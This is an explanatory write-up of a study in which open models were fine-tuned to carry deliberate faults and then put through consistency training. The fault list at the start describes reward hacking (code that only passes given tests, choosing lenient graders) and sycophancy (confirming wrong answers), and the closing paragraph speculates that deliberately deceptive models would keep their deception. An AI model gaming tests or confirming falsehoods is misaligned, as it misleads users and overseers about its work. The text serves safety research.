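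### Consistency training on deliberately faulty models

If training reinforces whatever is coherent in a model, it could also reinforce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani tested this by fine-tuning seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

- Reward hacking: the models learned to cheat on harmless tasks, for example by writing code that only passes the given tests or by choosing the most lenient grader.
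- Emergent misalignment: training on risky financial advice led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation: the models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".
- Sycophancy: about 20 examples showed a user correctly stating the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirming it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18.

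The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of them trained a model on its own answers to new prompts:

- Self-confidence kept the answer to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, out of three.
- Diverse decoding produced three answers by different sampling procedures and let a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency kept a direct answer if it agreed with a step-by-step answer or one in a structured format.
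- Self-refinement had the model revise a draft.
- Self-rewarding had it score its own answer and put the score in front.

The other two methods compare a neutral prompt with one containing a cue that tends to trigger the fault, such as a user's wrong answer. For both prompts, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the same output, while activation consistency training (ACT) teaches it to produce matching internal activations.

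The table shows how often each fault became less common. The average change is in percentage points and covers the five methods that use the model's own answers, on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Rate before | Fell, own answers, up to 20B | Average change | Fell, ACT | Fell, BCT | Fell, own answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 58% of runs | −9.1 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
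| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 61% | −1.8 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 46% | −0.3 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 24% | +4.2 | 10% | 35% | 40% |

The results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. The figure for reward hacking across all methods and model sizes is 63%, but it drops to 53% without ACT and BCT, which is hardly better than chance. The evidence that sycophancy usually grew is much stronger.

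The near-perfect results for ACT and BCT may come partly from damage to the models' general abilities. Models trained with these methods scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Both methods still raised sycophancy, ACT by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0.

As a further side effect, consistency training raised the average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. One appendix describes higher scores as safer, but the main text correctly describes the rise as harmful.

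### Why a stable fault survives

Reward hacking and sycophancy were about equally common before consistency training, so frequency alone can't explain why reward hacking tended to fall and sycophancy to rise. Africa and Mani suggest that the difference is stability, since the reward-hacking models' answers varied widely while the sycophantic models' answers were uniform.

Variety among a model's wrong answers might matter. Suppose a model cheats on 76% of its attempts, split equally among five tricks. Each trick then appears about 15% of the time and the honest answer 24%, so a method that looks for the most common answer finds the honest one. If a sycophantic model instead gave the same wrong confirmation 78% of the time, the method would reinforce that answer, as training on majority votes can reinforce a wrong majority.

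The researchers measured stability by comparing the training labels produced by 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The KL divergence between the two sets of labels was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but comparing two models doesn't directly measure how much one model's answers vary between prompts.

They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. In practice, the scores had little relation to the faults, and training on a single unselected answer often worked as well. Most of the change therefore seems to come from training the model on its own outputs, whichever ones a method selects.

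A control experiment supports this for reward hacking. Training on one answer per prompt, built from the most probable token at each step, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. It lowered average sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while self-refinement raised it by 7.8. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy, though only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control. When an outside reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

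Reward hacking rose in all ten 70B runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models cheat more coherently, so consistency training no longer removes the cheating. This result is tentative because each configuration used only one random seed.

### From artificial faults to deployed models

Africa and Mani recommend using supervised fine-tuning or human feedback to remove stable faults, such as sycophancy, before consistency training. Developers should not assume that choosing from more candidate answers makes a model safer. They should test for harmful behaviour after consistency training, at the model size they intend to deploy.

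These recommendations matter because developers already train models on selected or revised versions of the models' own answers. But the experiments used faults the researchers had introduced deliberately, and the sycophantic models agreed with wrong answers far more often than a developer would probably tolerate. Earlier work found that ACT reduces sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani explain that ordinary models usually answer neutral prompts without sycophancy, so copying those answers spreads good behaviour. In their own models, the answers to neutral prompts often contained the fault.

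Earlier human feedback had a strong protective effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the model's own answers raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but not in the instruction-tuned one. Most deployed assistants have had such feedback, which is reassuring, but ICM starts from a pretrained model that has had none. ICM may not raise sycophancy in the same way, since Africa and Mani did not test it and the assistant that Wen and colleagues trained with it scored well on safety. Measuring sycophancy before and after ICM would help settle the question.

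The experiments also leave out models that deliberately deceive their developers. Africa and Mani expect such deception to be coherent and directed at a goal, so consistency training would tend to preserve it.
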